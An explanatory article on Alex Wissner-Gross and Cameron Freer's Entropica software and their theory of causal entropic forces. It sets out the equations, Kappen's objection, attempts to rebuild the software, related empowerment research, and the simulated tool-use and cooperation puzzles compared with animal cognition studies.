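# Entropica: Alex Wissner-Gross's software and its claimed demonstrations of intelligent behavior

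## How Entropica works, and its simplest case: a particle in a box

Entropica is software that pushes objects in small simulated worlds toward states from which many futures are possible. The American physicist Alex Wissner-Gross presented it in 2013 with the mathematician Cameron Freer. In the demonstrations, a cart balances a pole, one disk uses another as a tool, and two disks cooperate. A promotional video also includes stock trading. According to its makers, the software does all this without an explicit goal, meaning a target state or task reward written into the program.

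The theory behind the software comes from *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), a five-page letter that *Physical Review Letters* received on 24 May 2012 and published on 19 April 2013. In a note to the letter, Wissner-Gross and Freer promised to put their simulation software on a public website. Wissner-Gross, who received his doctorate in physics from Harvard in 2007, had posts at Harvard's Institute for Applied Computational Science and the MIT Media Laboratory when the letter appeared. Freer had done his share of the work in the mathematics department of the University of Hawaii at Manoa. Wissner-Gross also lists on his website a provisional US patent application from 2012 for a "causal entropy engine".

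### Entropy, and forces that come from it

A system's macrostate is a coarse description of its condition, such as the volume of a gas, while its microstates are the exact arrangements of all its parts. Many microstates usually fit one macrostate, and entropy measures how many. If W equally likely microstates fit, the entropy is S = k_B ln W, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which gives entropy its physical units.

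Differences in entropy can produce a force. A rubber band consists of long chain molecules, which can lie straight in very few ways and crumpled in a great many. Heat jostles the chains all the time, and nearly every jostle leaves a stretched chain a little more crumpled, so the band pulls its ends together. The standard equation for such an entropic force is

F(X₀) = T ∇S(X), evaluated at X = X₀

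where X₀ is the present macrostate, T the temperature and ∇ the gradient, which gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steep the rise is.

Wissner-Gross and Freer keep the form of this equation and change what it counts. Their microstates are whole paths, each one a complete history of the system from now until a fixed time τ ahead, the time horizon. All the paths that start from the same present state together make up one macrostate. Its entropy, the causal path entropy, is

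S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

Here x(0) is the present state, x(t) is one possible path from it, and Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system takes that path. Dx(t) means that the integral runs over every possible path. If the number of paths is finite, the integral becomes the sum −Σ p ln p, which equals ln N for N equally likely paths (leaving out k_B). *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019), which applies the same measure to a toy model of a poverty trap, explains the name "causal path entropy": the measure is causal because it covers all pathways causally connected to the starting state, and an entropy because it expresses how unpredictable the choice among them is. The paper uses the measure only as a description and does not endorse the further claim that intelligent agents tend to maximize it, which it describes as controversial.

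The causal entropic force is then

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

The causal path temperature T_c sets the strength of the force. The equation has the same form as the one for the rubber band, but the rubber band's pull comes from jostling that is happening at that moment, while a causal entropic force depends on what might happen over the next τ seconds. Nothing in ordinary mechanics supplies such a force, so Entropica has to compute it and add it to the object's other forces. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that adaptive behavior in nature may arise in this way, but their simulations show only what an object does once somebody applies the force to it.

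### From the equation to a program

No computer can add up every possible path, so the equation needs a form that a program can estimate from samples. Wissner-Gross and Freer get one by assuming that a heat reservoir at temperature T_r gives the forced object (the part of the system that the causal entropic force acts on) a random kick at short, regular intervals. The kicks follow a bell curve with mean zero, and between kicks the motion is deterministic. Now shift the starting point a little to the right. For the first short leg of the path, this changes the probability exactly as shifting the leg's endpoint a little to the left would. With bell-curve kicks, the size of that change is proportional to the first kick. The gradient therefore turns into an average over first kicks:

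F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c / T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

where j labels the coordinate of the forced object and f_j(0) is the first random kick along it. In words, the force is an average of possible first moves, each weighted by the diversity of the long paths that it opens. The diversity takes in every object in the simulated world, including those that the force never touches directly.

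The fullest recipe for the sampling comes from Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, who adapted and simplified the 2013 derivation for a crowd of moving particles. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Freeze the world in its present state.
2. From that state, simulate N random futures of length τ and store the first kick of each, f_n(0).
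3. For each future, estimate how much room the path explored. Hornischer and colleagues take the mean squared distance of the path's points from their average position and call it Ω_n.
4. Average the first kicks, with the weight ln(Ω_n / ⟨Ω⟩) on each, where ⟨Ω⟩ is the mean over all the sampled futures.
5. Multiply by 2T_c / T_r, apply the result as a force for one short time step, and start again.

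With just two sampled futures, a kick of +1 (rightward) might lead to a path that explores 4 units of area, and a kick of −1 (leftward) to one that explores 1 unit. The mean area is 2.5, so the weights are ln(4/2.5) = 0.47 and ln(1/2.5) = −0.92. Multiplying the leftward kick by its negative weight makes it point right, so the average of the weighted kicks is (0.47 + 0.92) / 2, or about 0.69 to the right. The object moves toward the roomier side, and both the open path on the right and the cramped path on the left contribute to that push.

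This method requires a simulator that can predict how the world will change. Wissner-Gross and Freer supply the equations of motion for their published examples. For agents in general, they suggest sampling from "learned models of their world", which they leave for others to build.

They also write that only two free parameters, T_c and τ, determine the force. That is true of the general equation, but to run a simulation, somebody also has to choose which object the force acts on, where the boundaries lie and how strong the random kicks are.

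### When the force vanishes, and when it does something

Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force is zero. The first is a system whose dynamics are the same everywhere, such as a particle in endless empty space, which has the same possible futures from every position. The force also disappears as τ shrinks to zero, because paths then have no time to differ. The third case is a deterministic system in a deterministic environment, where each state leads to exactly one path.

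Outside these cases the force exists but may have little effect. Wissner-Gross and Freer report that non-trivial behavior arose in all four of their example systems under two conditions. The energy scale of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the energy scale of the system's own motion, and τ had to be longer than that motion's characteristic time. For the cart and pole, this means enough energy to lift a hanging pole, and a horizon longer than the pole would need to swing through a semicircle under gravity. Whoever sets T_c and τ therefore needs at least a rough idea of the energies and times involved in the task, though these values do not specify what the object should do.

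### The particle in the box

The simplest of the four examples is a single particle in a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to the particle's motion in both directions, and it moved to the center, where the push from all sides held it. They explain informally that the center is farthest from the boundaries, so a particle wandering at random from there has the greatest variety of paths. They contrast this with plain diffusion, in which the particle's average position would also drift toward the center over time, because the walls confine it, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

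The letter presents the example as an illustration and reports it only as a picture and a film. It does not give the size of the box, the particle's mass, the values of T_c, T_r and τ, the interval between kicks or the number of sampled paths. It refers readers to a supplement for system details, calculation details and control experiments. It also gives no figures for how close to the center the particle settles or how often it gets there.

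A version small enough to count by hand shows where the push comes from. The box is a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and the particle takes two steps, each one cell to the left or right. That makes four possible step sequences from every cell. Only those that stay inside the box count, and they are treated as equally likely. (*The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, which extends the method to animal groups, interprets the 2013 paper as giving every available path equal probability.) From cell 3, all four sequences stay inside. From cell 2, the sequence left-left leaves the box, and from cell 1, both sequences that begin with a step to the left do.

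| Cell | Paths that stay inside | Entropy if only these count | Entropy if every step sequence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| 2 | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| 3 | 4 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| 4 | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| 5 | 2 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |

In the third column, the entropy rises toward cell 3 from both sides, so the force points to the center. The force is stronger near the walls because the entropy rises by 0.41 from cell 1 to cell 2, but by only 0.29 from cell 2 to cell 3.

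The toy example also shows why the horizon matters. In a row of nine cells, two steps are too few to reach a wall from cells 3 through 7. Each of those cells has all four paths available, so there is no push in the middle of the box. With four steps, the middle cell has all 16 paths available and its neighbors have 15, so the push toward the center returns.

The last column follows a different rule, in which a particle that hits a wall bounces and carries on, so no sequence is lost. Every cell then has four equally likely sequences. The entropy is 2 ln 2 everywhere, so its gradient is zero and nothing pushes the particle.

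### Kappen's objection

Two physicists published comments on the paper in 2013. In August, Enrique Canessa, of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, claimed in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that the main relations had already appeared in his own 2004 work. In December, Hilbert Kappen, of Radboud University in Nijmegen, challenged the method itself, arguing in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* that the causal entropic force is zero for systems like those in the paper.

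Kappen's argument works like the last column of the table. He divides time into short steps, each with a random kick. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. With bell-curve noise, the entropy of a step depends only on how strong the noise is (in one dimension it is half the logarithm of the variance, plus a constant), not on where the particle is or which other forces act on it. So if the noise is equally strong everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy, and the gradient is zero however short the time steps are. The heat reservoir in the 2013 paper has a single temperature and produces this kind of noise. If he is right, there is a fourth case in which the force vanishes, and it includes the particle in the box.

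In his view, using continuous time does not fix the definition. As the time steps shrink to zero, the path entropy diverges and must be replaced by a relative entropy, which compares the system's motion with a reference motion. It can vary from place to place and might supply a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference motion.

Kappen then considers the walls. If they absorbed the particle, some paths would end there, and the entropy could depend on the starting point. The behavior would then be "entirely the result of the interaction of the system with the walls". He sets this aside because Wissner-Gross and Freer state that collisions in their examples are elastic, meaning the particle bounces off without losing energy. He argues that a path that bounces is a mirror image of the path that would have gone straight on, and that mirroring leaves the entropy unchanged.

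A remark in the 2013 paper's derivation seems to point the other way, but it is consistent with both discarded paths and elastic walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer drop a term from the equations on the grounds that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero. If this means that such paths are discarded, the result is the third column of the table and a push to the center. But the remark is also true of elastic walls, because a path that bounces never leaves the region. It doesn't specify where the probability of the paths that would have escaped goes, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

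Kappen's mirror argument also depends on what counts as a path. If a particle in cell 1 bounces into cell 2 when it draws a step to the left, both possible first steps lead to cell 2. When paths include only positions, the four sequences then merge into two distinct paths, and the entropy of cell 1 falls back to ln 2. But paths in the 2013 paper also include momentum, and a particle that has bounced generally arrives at a different speed from one that came directly. The paths therefore remain distinct, and Kappen's conclusion holds under the paper's definition.

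If the walls are elastic, the published formula gives no force on the particle. Its move to the center must then come from something in the software that the formula leaves out, and the equation does not explain the demonstration. If the program discards escaping paths, the formula does yield the reported result, but only because of the walls. That would not be much of a problem for Wissner-Gross and Freer, who say they use a bounded region to make one place differ from another. Kappen's proof does not apply if some of the moving parts are hidden from the calculation. He writes that this might account for the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply.

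The method of Hornischer and colleagues suggests what could produce the force. Their sampled paths bounce elastically, as Kappen assumes, yet a force appears because step 3 uses the area a path explores as a stand-in for the path's exact probability, which the program never computes. A path that an obstacle has folded back on itself covers less area than one that ran free, so the estimate drops near obstacles even where the exact path entropy would be flat. In their simulations of 800 particles in a square 80 particle diameters wide, the pattern depended on how far the sampled paths reached. The particles were scattered at random when the reach was 0.8 diameters, lined up in short chains at 3.2 and formed a honeycomb of cells at 10. If Entropica estimates diversity in a similar way, Kappen can be right about the equation while the particle still goes to the center. The software would then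 be maximizing something like the area future paths cover, which is a reasonable goal but not the quantity the paper defines.

### Attempts to rebuild the software

Hornischer and colleagues built their own implementation and published it in a peer-reviewed journal, but they simulated crowds, not a single particle in a box. Hobby programmers have tried the single-particle experiment. The GitHub user dyth began a rebuild in June 2017 under the paper's title, *Causal Entropic Forces*, working from the letter and its supplement. The program generates random walks, estimates how densely their endpoints cluster, and moves the particle accordingly. According to the project's description in November 2024, the code still "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably". The computed push pointed the wrong way, which dyth attributed to an error in the code.

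One possible error appears in the description itself, which has the particle move toward the future state that the walks visit most often, whereas the method gives more weight to the rare ones. *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, a programmer's account of repairing someone else's Python version, explains that this requires a minus sign, so that when many proposed actions lead to similar outcomes, the program does the opposite of those actions. With the minus sign in place, the particle went to the center of the box and stayed near it.

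Both projects are weak evidence. The author of the failed rebuild admits it has a bug, so we can infer almost nothing about the original from it. The successful one measures how endpoints spread out rather than the entropy of whole paths. Still, the projects make it plausible that a rough measure of open options can easily produce the centering effect without the exact formula.

A third hobby project, *AutonomousAgents* by Fishberg, Wong and Huver, ran into a different problem. It reduced the method to counting. At each turn in a maze, the program simulates random continuations and takes the direction with the most acceptable outcomes. They then applied the same rule to both sides in checkers. Neither side tried to beat the other, because a won game is over and has no further moves to count. They note that getting a player to try to win would require redefining "entropy" so that a victory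 has a large positive value, which amounts to writing in a goal.

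## Balancing a pole without being told to

The second published example is harder than centering a particle in a box. A cart runs along a track, and a pole hangs from a hinge on the cart. Nothing pushes the pole directly, so a cart of limited strength has to move back and forth in time with the swing until the pole has enough energy to reach the top. The cart then has to keep making small corrections, like a person balancing a broom on one palm. Balancing the pole is a standard exercise in control engineering, and researchers also use it as a simple model of standing and walking on two legs.

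Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to the cart and started with the pole hanging straight down. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with a slight sway that reminded them of the small drifts in posture of a person standing still. As with the box, they show the result in a picture and a film, and they give no swing-up time or success rate in the letter.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's explanation depends on gravity. An upright pole can fall to any angle on either side using almost no energy, so it can easily reach many futures, while a hanging pole has to be lifted to reach other angles. They also explain why the cart doesn't keep the pole whirling around, which would take it through every angle too. Paths include momentum as well as position, and a pole that is spinning clockwise mostly keeps spinning clockwise, which limits the range of angular momenta (roughly, speeds and directions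 of turning) it can reach. The argument is informal, and the letter doesn't compare the path entropy of a balanced pole with that of a spinning one.

A light one-meter pole with a 100-gram weight at its tip illustrates the two conditions for non-trivial behavior. Raising the weight from the bottom to the top takes about 2 joules, so the energy scale of the forcing, k_B T_c, would have to exceed that. This puts the causal path temperature T_c above 10²³ kelvin, but T_c is unrelated to the cart's physical temperature. A free swing through a semicircle takes about 1.2 seconds, so the time horizon τ would have to be longer than that.

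### What pushes the cart

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a psychologist and a computer scientist at New York University, attacked the physics in a 2013 article for *The New Yorker*, which the blog phymath999 (2014) reprints. They called it "make-believe" and wrote of the balancing cart, "No actual physical law 'enables' an unaided cart to do this." They are right about real carts, because a hanging pole is already in its state of lowest energy and an unaided cart has no source for the 2 joules needed to raise it. In the simulation, the energy comes from a force that the program adds.

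How much this objection matters depends on what the force is supposed to be, and the letter can be read in two ways. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe their puzzles as solved by "a simple physical process" and propose a thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior, which sounds like a claim about nature. But they also suggest that agents might estimate the force internally, by sampling futures from learned models of the world. The agent would then calculate the force, and a motor or muscle would do the pushing. A robot that balanced a pole this way would break no physical law, so the objection does not apply to it.

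Wissner-Gross went further in an e-mail to Marcus and Davis, describing causal entropic forces as a "new biophysical model" for explaining intelligent behavior in humans and other animals. That hypothesis needs evidence from living things, which a simulated cart can't provide. Marcus and Davis point out that nobody has shown such processes at work in neurons or muscles.

The science writer Philip Ball defended the paper against criticism in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), replying that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed an invented rule, and that they learn from the answer. He thought the "biophysical" remark could be read as a claim about how animals work, or as only offering a simple model whose behavior looks similar, as some mechanical models produce something like walking. The cart-and-pole demonstration can support only the second reading, because it suggests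 that a rule of roughly this kind is enough to produce balancing but doesn't show whether any animal uses one.

### Was there a goal?

Wissner-Gross played the Entropica video during his TEDx talk, and the subtitles appear in Amara's *A new equation for intelligence*. The narrator calls the balancing remarkable partly "because we never gave Entropica a goal" and adds that the software "simply decided on its own to balance the pole."

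If "goal" means an explicit goal, the first statement fits everything in the letter. The usual way to balance a pole is to write down a reward for keeping it upright, and the equation for the causal entropic force contains no such term. The same equation moves a particle to the middle of a box, where a reward for being upright would be useless. The lack of such a reward is therefore a real difference from an ordinary controller.

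At every step, the program pushes the cart in the direction that increases causal path entropy, a quantity its designers chose. Balancing the pole is a means of increasing it. Wissner-Gross says something close to this in the talk, where he argues that goal seeking follows from a long-term drive toward future freedom of action. He compares goal seeking to going through a tunnel to reach many different places on the other side. The narrator's statement that the software "decided on its own" is false if it means that the software had no objective and chose one for itself, and a general audience would probably understand it that way.

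The designers also supplied more than the quantity to maximize:

| Supplied by the designers | Effect on the pole |
|---|---|
| Causal path entropy as the thing to maximize | Varied futures count in a state's favor; stillness and saved energy do not |
| Force strength (T_c) | Determines whether the cart can lift the pole at all |
| Time horizon (τ) | Determines whether the sampled futures last long enough to differ |
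| Choice of forced object | The cart has to raise the pole indirectly |
| Boundaries | Limit the paths that count as possible |
| Simulator | Lets the program predict the pole with the correct equations of motion |

None of these items specifies the upright position, but some make the task much easier. The simulator probably helps most. It supplies the right equations, so the program never has to learn how a pole behaves, which is a large part of the problem for an animal or a robot.

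### Empowerment

Other researchers had already balanced a pole without a task reward. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 and first tried it in small grid worlds. It measures, in the words of Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, "how much causal influence an agent has on the world it can perceive." In its simplest form, the empowerment of a state x is

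C(x) = max I(X′; A | x)

where A is a sequence of actions, X′ is the state that the agent senses afterward, and I is their mutual information, meaning how much the actions tell us about the result. The maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, C is ln 4. If they all lead to the same result, it is zero.

Unlike empowerment, causal path entropy is not restricted to what the agent brings about. A boat adrift in a storm without a rudder has many possible futures, but its crew has no empowerment because nothing they do affects which one happens.

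Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, applied the measure to a pole on a cart more than four years before the 2013 paper. Their simulated agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. For a given state, they ran all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and calculated how much control these gave over the pole's final angle, which they sorted into 101 bins. At each step, the agent made whichever push led to the state with more empowerment, and this kept the pole up. Klyubin and colleagues write that they supplied the system's dynamics, actuators and sensors, but no goal specific to the pole.

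However, their agent could not have performed Entropica's swing-up. Once the pole leaned past a critical angle, no sequence of ten pushes could affect where it ended up, so empowerment dropped to zero and the agent had no basis for choosing one push over another.

They also found that a pole leaning to one side but already turning back toward the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits higher than an upright one. The agent could not reach those states by its own pushes, so in practice it balanced the pole. The idea that options are greatest at the top is therefore only approximately true, at least for this measure, and the behavior also depends on which states the cart can reach.

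Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, replaced the grid of discrete states with continuous ones. In some experiments, they also left the agent to learn how its world worked, by building a statistical model from the results of its actions while using empowerment to choose them. According to *Empowerment* (2013), a survey of the field, their controller swung a pendulum up and held it there, even when it needed several swings to gain enough energy. It could also be applied to riding a simulated bicycle and to a double pendulum driven only at the middle joint.

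Earlier work had already shown that a pole could be swung up without a reward. It had also used a learned model to choose actions, which Wissner-Gross and Freer only suggest. Their letter doesn't mention empowerment or cite any of this work. In his talk, Wissner-Gross credits recent robot motion planning methods that maximize future freedom of action, but he doesn't name them. Salge and colleagues describe the 2013 proposal as "a very similar action principle" with a different motivation, drawn from thermodynamics rather than evolution and psychology. Entropica did go beyond the 2008 result in one respect, because its pole started out hanging down.

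### Why the top is special

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, by Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), relates the two measures by generalizing empowerment so that the actions and the observed results can each last for any length of time. If the agent acts only once, at the start, and the whole path that follows counts as the result, the formula gives what they call a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, which ignores any variety that the agent doesn't control.

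For weak pushes, they show that all these measures depend on how sensitive the future is to the agent's actions. In the simplest case, with one direction of control, the formula reduces to

C = ½ ln(1 + ρP)

where P is the power available for pushing and ρ measures how strongly the future responds. An upright pole responds far more than a hanging one. Suppose that a small kick starts the one-meter pole from the earlier example turning at one degree per second, with the hinge held still. If the pole was upright, it will have tilted by almost 4 degrees after one second and by more than 17 after a second and a half. If it was hanging, it will never move more than about a third of a degree, because gravity keeps pulling it back.

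Tiomkin and colleagues tested the measures on a pendulum whose motor, limited to 1 newton-meter of torque, was too weak to lift it in one go. With a horizon of only half a second, ordinary empowerment brought the pendulum to the top after about 13 seconds and the kicked version after about 10. Very small torques then held it there. At each moment the controller only had to find the more sensitive of the nearby states, so it did not need to look ahead to the finished swing-up. In a separate simulation, ordinary empowerment also raised a hanging pole on a cart, with force applied only to the cart.

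These results bear on Kappen's objection that the exact causal path entropy is the same in every state of such a system. The kicked version varies from state to state because it measures the response to a push and leaves out the background randomness. Wissner-Gross and Freer's reason for singling out the upright position therefore holds up fairly well, but for a different quantity from the one in their letter.

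Later work replaced step-by-step calculation with learned policies. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), such a policy reliably swung a pendulum upright, and the method also worked in environments whose dynamics were unknown.

### An agent that keeps the pole moving

An empowerment agent values having options, but it need not use them, and in practice it tends to hold the pole nearly still. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, designed an agent that benefits from actually doing different things. It maximizes the expected value of

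Σ γᵗ [α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t)]

The first H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in its present state. The second is the entropy of the state that follows, and α and β weight the two terms. The factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. A dead agent has only one action left, doing nothing, so its entropy is zero from then on. The agent therefore avoids dying even though it receives no separate reward for survival.

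In the main cart-and-pole experiment, β was zero, so only the variety of actions counted. The agent could push the cart left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing. It died if the cart reached either end of the track or the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. In runs of 200,000 steps (a little over an hour of simulated time), Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, whatever the pole's angle.

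The reward-driven agent kept the pole close to vertical, where it was safest. The path-occupancy agent traveled widely along the track and kept swinging the pole from side to side through many angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. More random actions alone did not explain this variety, because the reward-driven agent's behavior still varied much less when they added enough random actions to make the two agents' average lifetimes match. An empowerment agent that looked three steps ahead also stayed near the upright position. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that causal entropic agents do the same, citing the 2013 paper, but they did not run one.

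This was a balancing task with no swing-up, and the result depended heavily on the 36-degree limit. The agent got no reward for holding up the pole, but letting it fall past that limit was fatal. Kiefer (2025) makes the general point in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* that the apparent goals of path-occupancy agents depend on a "survival instinct" implicit in how the system is set up. Entropica's pole could hang or spin freely, so its swing-up didn't rely on a rule of this kind.

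Kiefer treats empowerment, path occupancy and active inference (a theory in which agents act so that their observations match what they expect) as variations on one idea, maximizing entropy under constraints. He includes causal entropic forcing through the kicked version that Tiomkin and colleagues derived. The approach is now part of a wider field, usually called intrinsic motivation, and researchers have applied it to bodies that are harder to control than a pole. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that learned to steady itself, walk around and sometimes jump, with no reward for any of it, although a fall still ended the run. Empowerment remains hard to compute. Tiomkin and colleagues note that no efficient method exists for arbitrary systems, and their own shortcut assumes that the agent's pushes are weak.

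## Tool use and cooperation between simulated disks

The other two examples in the 2013 paper are puzzles with several moving objects. Wissner-Gross and Freer used the box and the pole as illustrations, but they chose the puzzles because tool use and social cooperation are part of the human "cognitive niche". According to cognitive niche theory, humans evolved unusual mental abilities that let them adapt faster than natural selection allows.

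### The tool use puzzle

The simulation contains three disks and a tube. The large disk represents an animal and is the only object to which the force is applied. A small disk outside the tube represents a possible tool. Another small disk, the target, rests inside the tube, which is too narrow for the large disk to enter.

In the simulation, the large disk collides with the tool disk, which enters the tube, hits the target and releases it. The large disk can then knock the target around directly, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call a sort of "play".

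Their explanation relies on the method measuring the diversity of paths over every object in the world. While the target is in the tube, it stays put in nearly every future. Once it is out, each collision can send it somewhere different. Futures that begin with a kick toward the tool disk free the target more often, so the weighted average of first kicks should point that way.

This works only if the time horizon covers the whole chain of collisions and some of the randomly sampled futures contain it. If one random future in a thousand frees the target, a program that samples 200 futures at each step would find a release in about 18 percent of its steps. If a task needed two such events in a row, only one future in a million would succeed, and the program would find one about once in 5,000 steps. The number of samples needed therefore grows quickly with the length of the chain. The letter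 doesn't give the number of futures the software sampled.

The puzzle follows experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use one object to reach another in a tight space. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites by poking a stem into a nest and pulling it out with soldier termites clinging to it, as *Dexterity and technique in termite fishing by chimpanzees* describes. In the Goualougo area of the Republic of the Congo, they use two tools in sequence. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, they first drive a stout stick into the ground to open a tunnel to a buried nest. They then fray the end of a long stem with their teeth, which makes more termites bite it, and feed it down the tunnel. New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs to get insects out of tree bark, as the British Trust for Ornithology's *Previous Rook research* notes.

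The disks' task looks more like the trap-tube problem, a laboratory test in which an animal uses a tool to push food out of a tube without losing it in a trap. Tebbich, Seed and colleagues, in *Non-tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, explain that an animal may avoid the trap because it understands cause and effect, or because it has learned a simple rule, such as watching the distance between food and trap. The disk puzzle has no trap, and adding one would reveal little about foresight, because Entropica's designers built it to simulate outcomes before every push.

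The simulation also leaves out most of what makes the task hard for an animal. As with the pole, the program has an accurate simulator, so it doesn't have to learn how the objects move. It also starts from the exact state of the simulated world, so it doesn't need perception. The target matters only because it can move, not because it is food, so replacing a peanut in the tube with a pebble would make no difference.

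The large disk also doesn't have to choose a tool, because only one loose object is available. Choosing is a large part of human tool use. Allen and Smith (2019) note in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* that four-year-olds can pick a hooked pipe cleaner over a straight one to get an object out of a narrow tube. Whether Entropica can transfer its skill to a new task depends on what transfer means. The same equation drives all four published examples, but somebody has to write an accurate simulator for each new world.

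### Does a freed disk add futures?

The puzzle also illustrates Kappen's objection that the exact causal path entropy is the same in every state. In the letter's method, random kicks act only on the forced object, here the large disk, and the other disks move only when something hits them. Different series of kicks produce different histories of the whole system even if the target is stuck, because the large disk's path differs. Freeing the target changes what happens in those histories but doesn't increase their number.

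Suppose the large disk can receive four equally likely series of kicks. If the target is stuck, none of them moves it. If the target is free and nearby, one series knocks it left, another knocks it right, and the other two miss.

| What the program counts | Entropy with the target stuck | Entropy with the target free |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of all the disks | ln 4 = 1.39 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Paths of the target only | 0 | 1.04 |

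The entropy rises only when the count leaves out the large disk. Kappen allows that hidden variables of this kind could explain the two puzzles, but he adds that the 2013 paper never mentions needing them. The letter counts all the moving parts, so hidden variables would make the demonstration work only by changing the method. A rough estimate of how much ground the disks cover, like the one that may explain the particle in the box, could also produce the result, because the target covers ground only when it is loose.

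Later work on empowerment made explicit the choice of what to measure. The thesis *Object Empowerment* describes general empowerment as an unspecific model of control and adapts it to tool use by measuring the agent's influence over particular objects it can manipulate. This seems a sensible fix, but someone has to decide which objects matter.

### The cooperation puzzle

Two disks representing animals sit in separate compartments with two light "handle" disks. A string connects the handles and winds around a horizontal bar that can move up and down. The target disk rests on the bar, out of reach. When both animal disks push down on the handles, the string pulls the target toward them.

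Wissner-Gross and Freer report that the animal disks first lined up and then pushed down in tandem. This brought the target within reach, and both disks began to knock it around. As in the tool puzzle, the explanation is that more futures are possible when the target is within reach.

Several design choices made joint pulling necessary:

- The separate compartments prevented one disk from doing the whole job.
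- Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag forces so that synchronized pulling produced a much larger force on the target than one-sided or badly timed pulling.
- They gave the two animal disks unequal starting positions, so that bad timing would pull the string away from one of them.

They state the last two choices in the letter, and neither is a trick. Any test of cooperation, including those for animals, has to reward cooperation. In the rook experiment described in Scientific American's *Avian Cooperation*, University of Cambridge researchers put food on a platform outside the birds' enclosure. A single string looped from the enclosure to the platform and back, and two birds had to pull both ends at once. In this kind of test, pulling only one end makes the other slide out of reach.

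Many species learn to pull together, so researchers use harder versions of the task to test whether the animals understand it. In a delay test, they let one animal in before its partner. An animal that knows it needs help should wait. *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks* reports that chimpanzees have waited 30 seconds and elephants 45, while dogs waited 2 seconds but not 15. *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* reports that rooks solved the basic task but failed when they had to wait. Seed, Clayton and Emery, who ran the rook experiment, suggested in *Cooperative problem solving in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* (2008) that cooperation may involve more complex thinking in chimpanzees than in rooks.

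In another control, the elephants saw no point in pulling when the partner could not reach the rope, according to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2011) reprints in *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk*. Without such checks, pulling together is weak evidence of understanding. In *Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding*, McGetrick, Brosche and colleagues (2025) studied pigs that could lift a log in pairs to get food. A pig alone with the log could open a door to let a partner in, but the pigs opened the door in every condition, even when no partner was there.

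The programmer could easily run a delay test by holding one disk back and checking whether the other waits to pull its handle. Entropica might pass, because pulling too early would take the string away and eliminate many possible futures. The main text of the letter reports no such test. It also gives no run counts, success rates or control results for either puzzle, and leaves the control experiments to the supplement.

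### What "independent" means

Wissner-Gross and Freer write that the two animal disks undergo "independent" causal entropic forcing. This most naturally means that the program calculates a separate force for each disk, with no signal between them and no rule that they should act together. The disks still affect each other's calculations, because the formula counts the paths of every object, including the other disk.

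Each disk responds to its partner's position and motion, but its sampled futures do not account for the causal entropic force that pushes the partner toward states with more possible futures. In the letter's derivation, sampled futures include friction, random kicks and ordinary mechanical forces, but not the causal entropic force. The partner in those futures therefore either receives random kicks or, if the program kicks only one disk at a time, changes its motion only through friction and collisions.

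This may be enough for coordination. When one disk is close to its handle, more of the sampled futures will happen to include a joint pull, which strengthens the push on the other disk toward its own handle. The disks could therefore synchronize without either one modeling the other's plans. *Cooperation in bottlenose dolphins* distinguishes animals that adjust their actions to a partner's in time or space from those that do so because they understand the partner's role. The disks adjust to each other, but the method doesn't require them to understand each other's roles.

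The disks also have no conflict of interest. If both calculations count all the objects, as the formula does, both disks are increasing the same quantity. Animals, however, want food for themselves. According to Discover's *Elephants give each other a helping trunk*, one of the elephants, a young female called NU, stood on her end of the rope so that it could not slip away, let her partner do the pulling, and still got her bowl of food.

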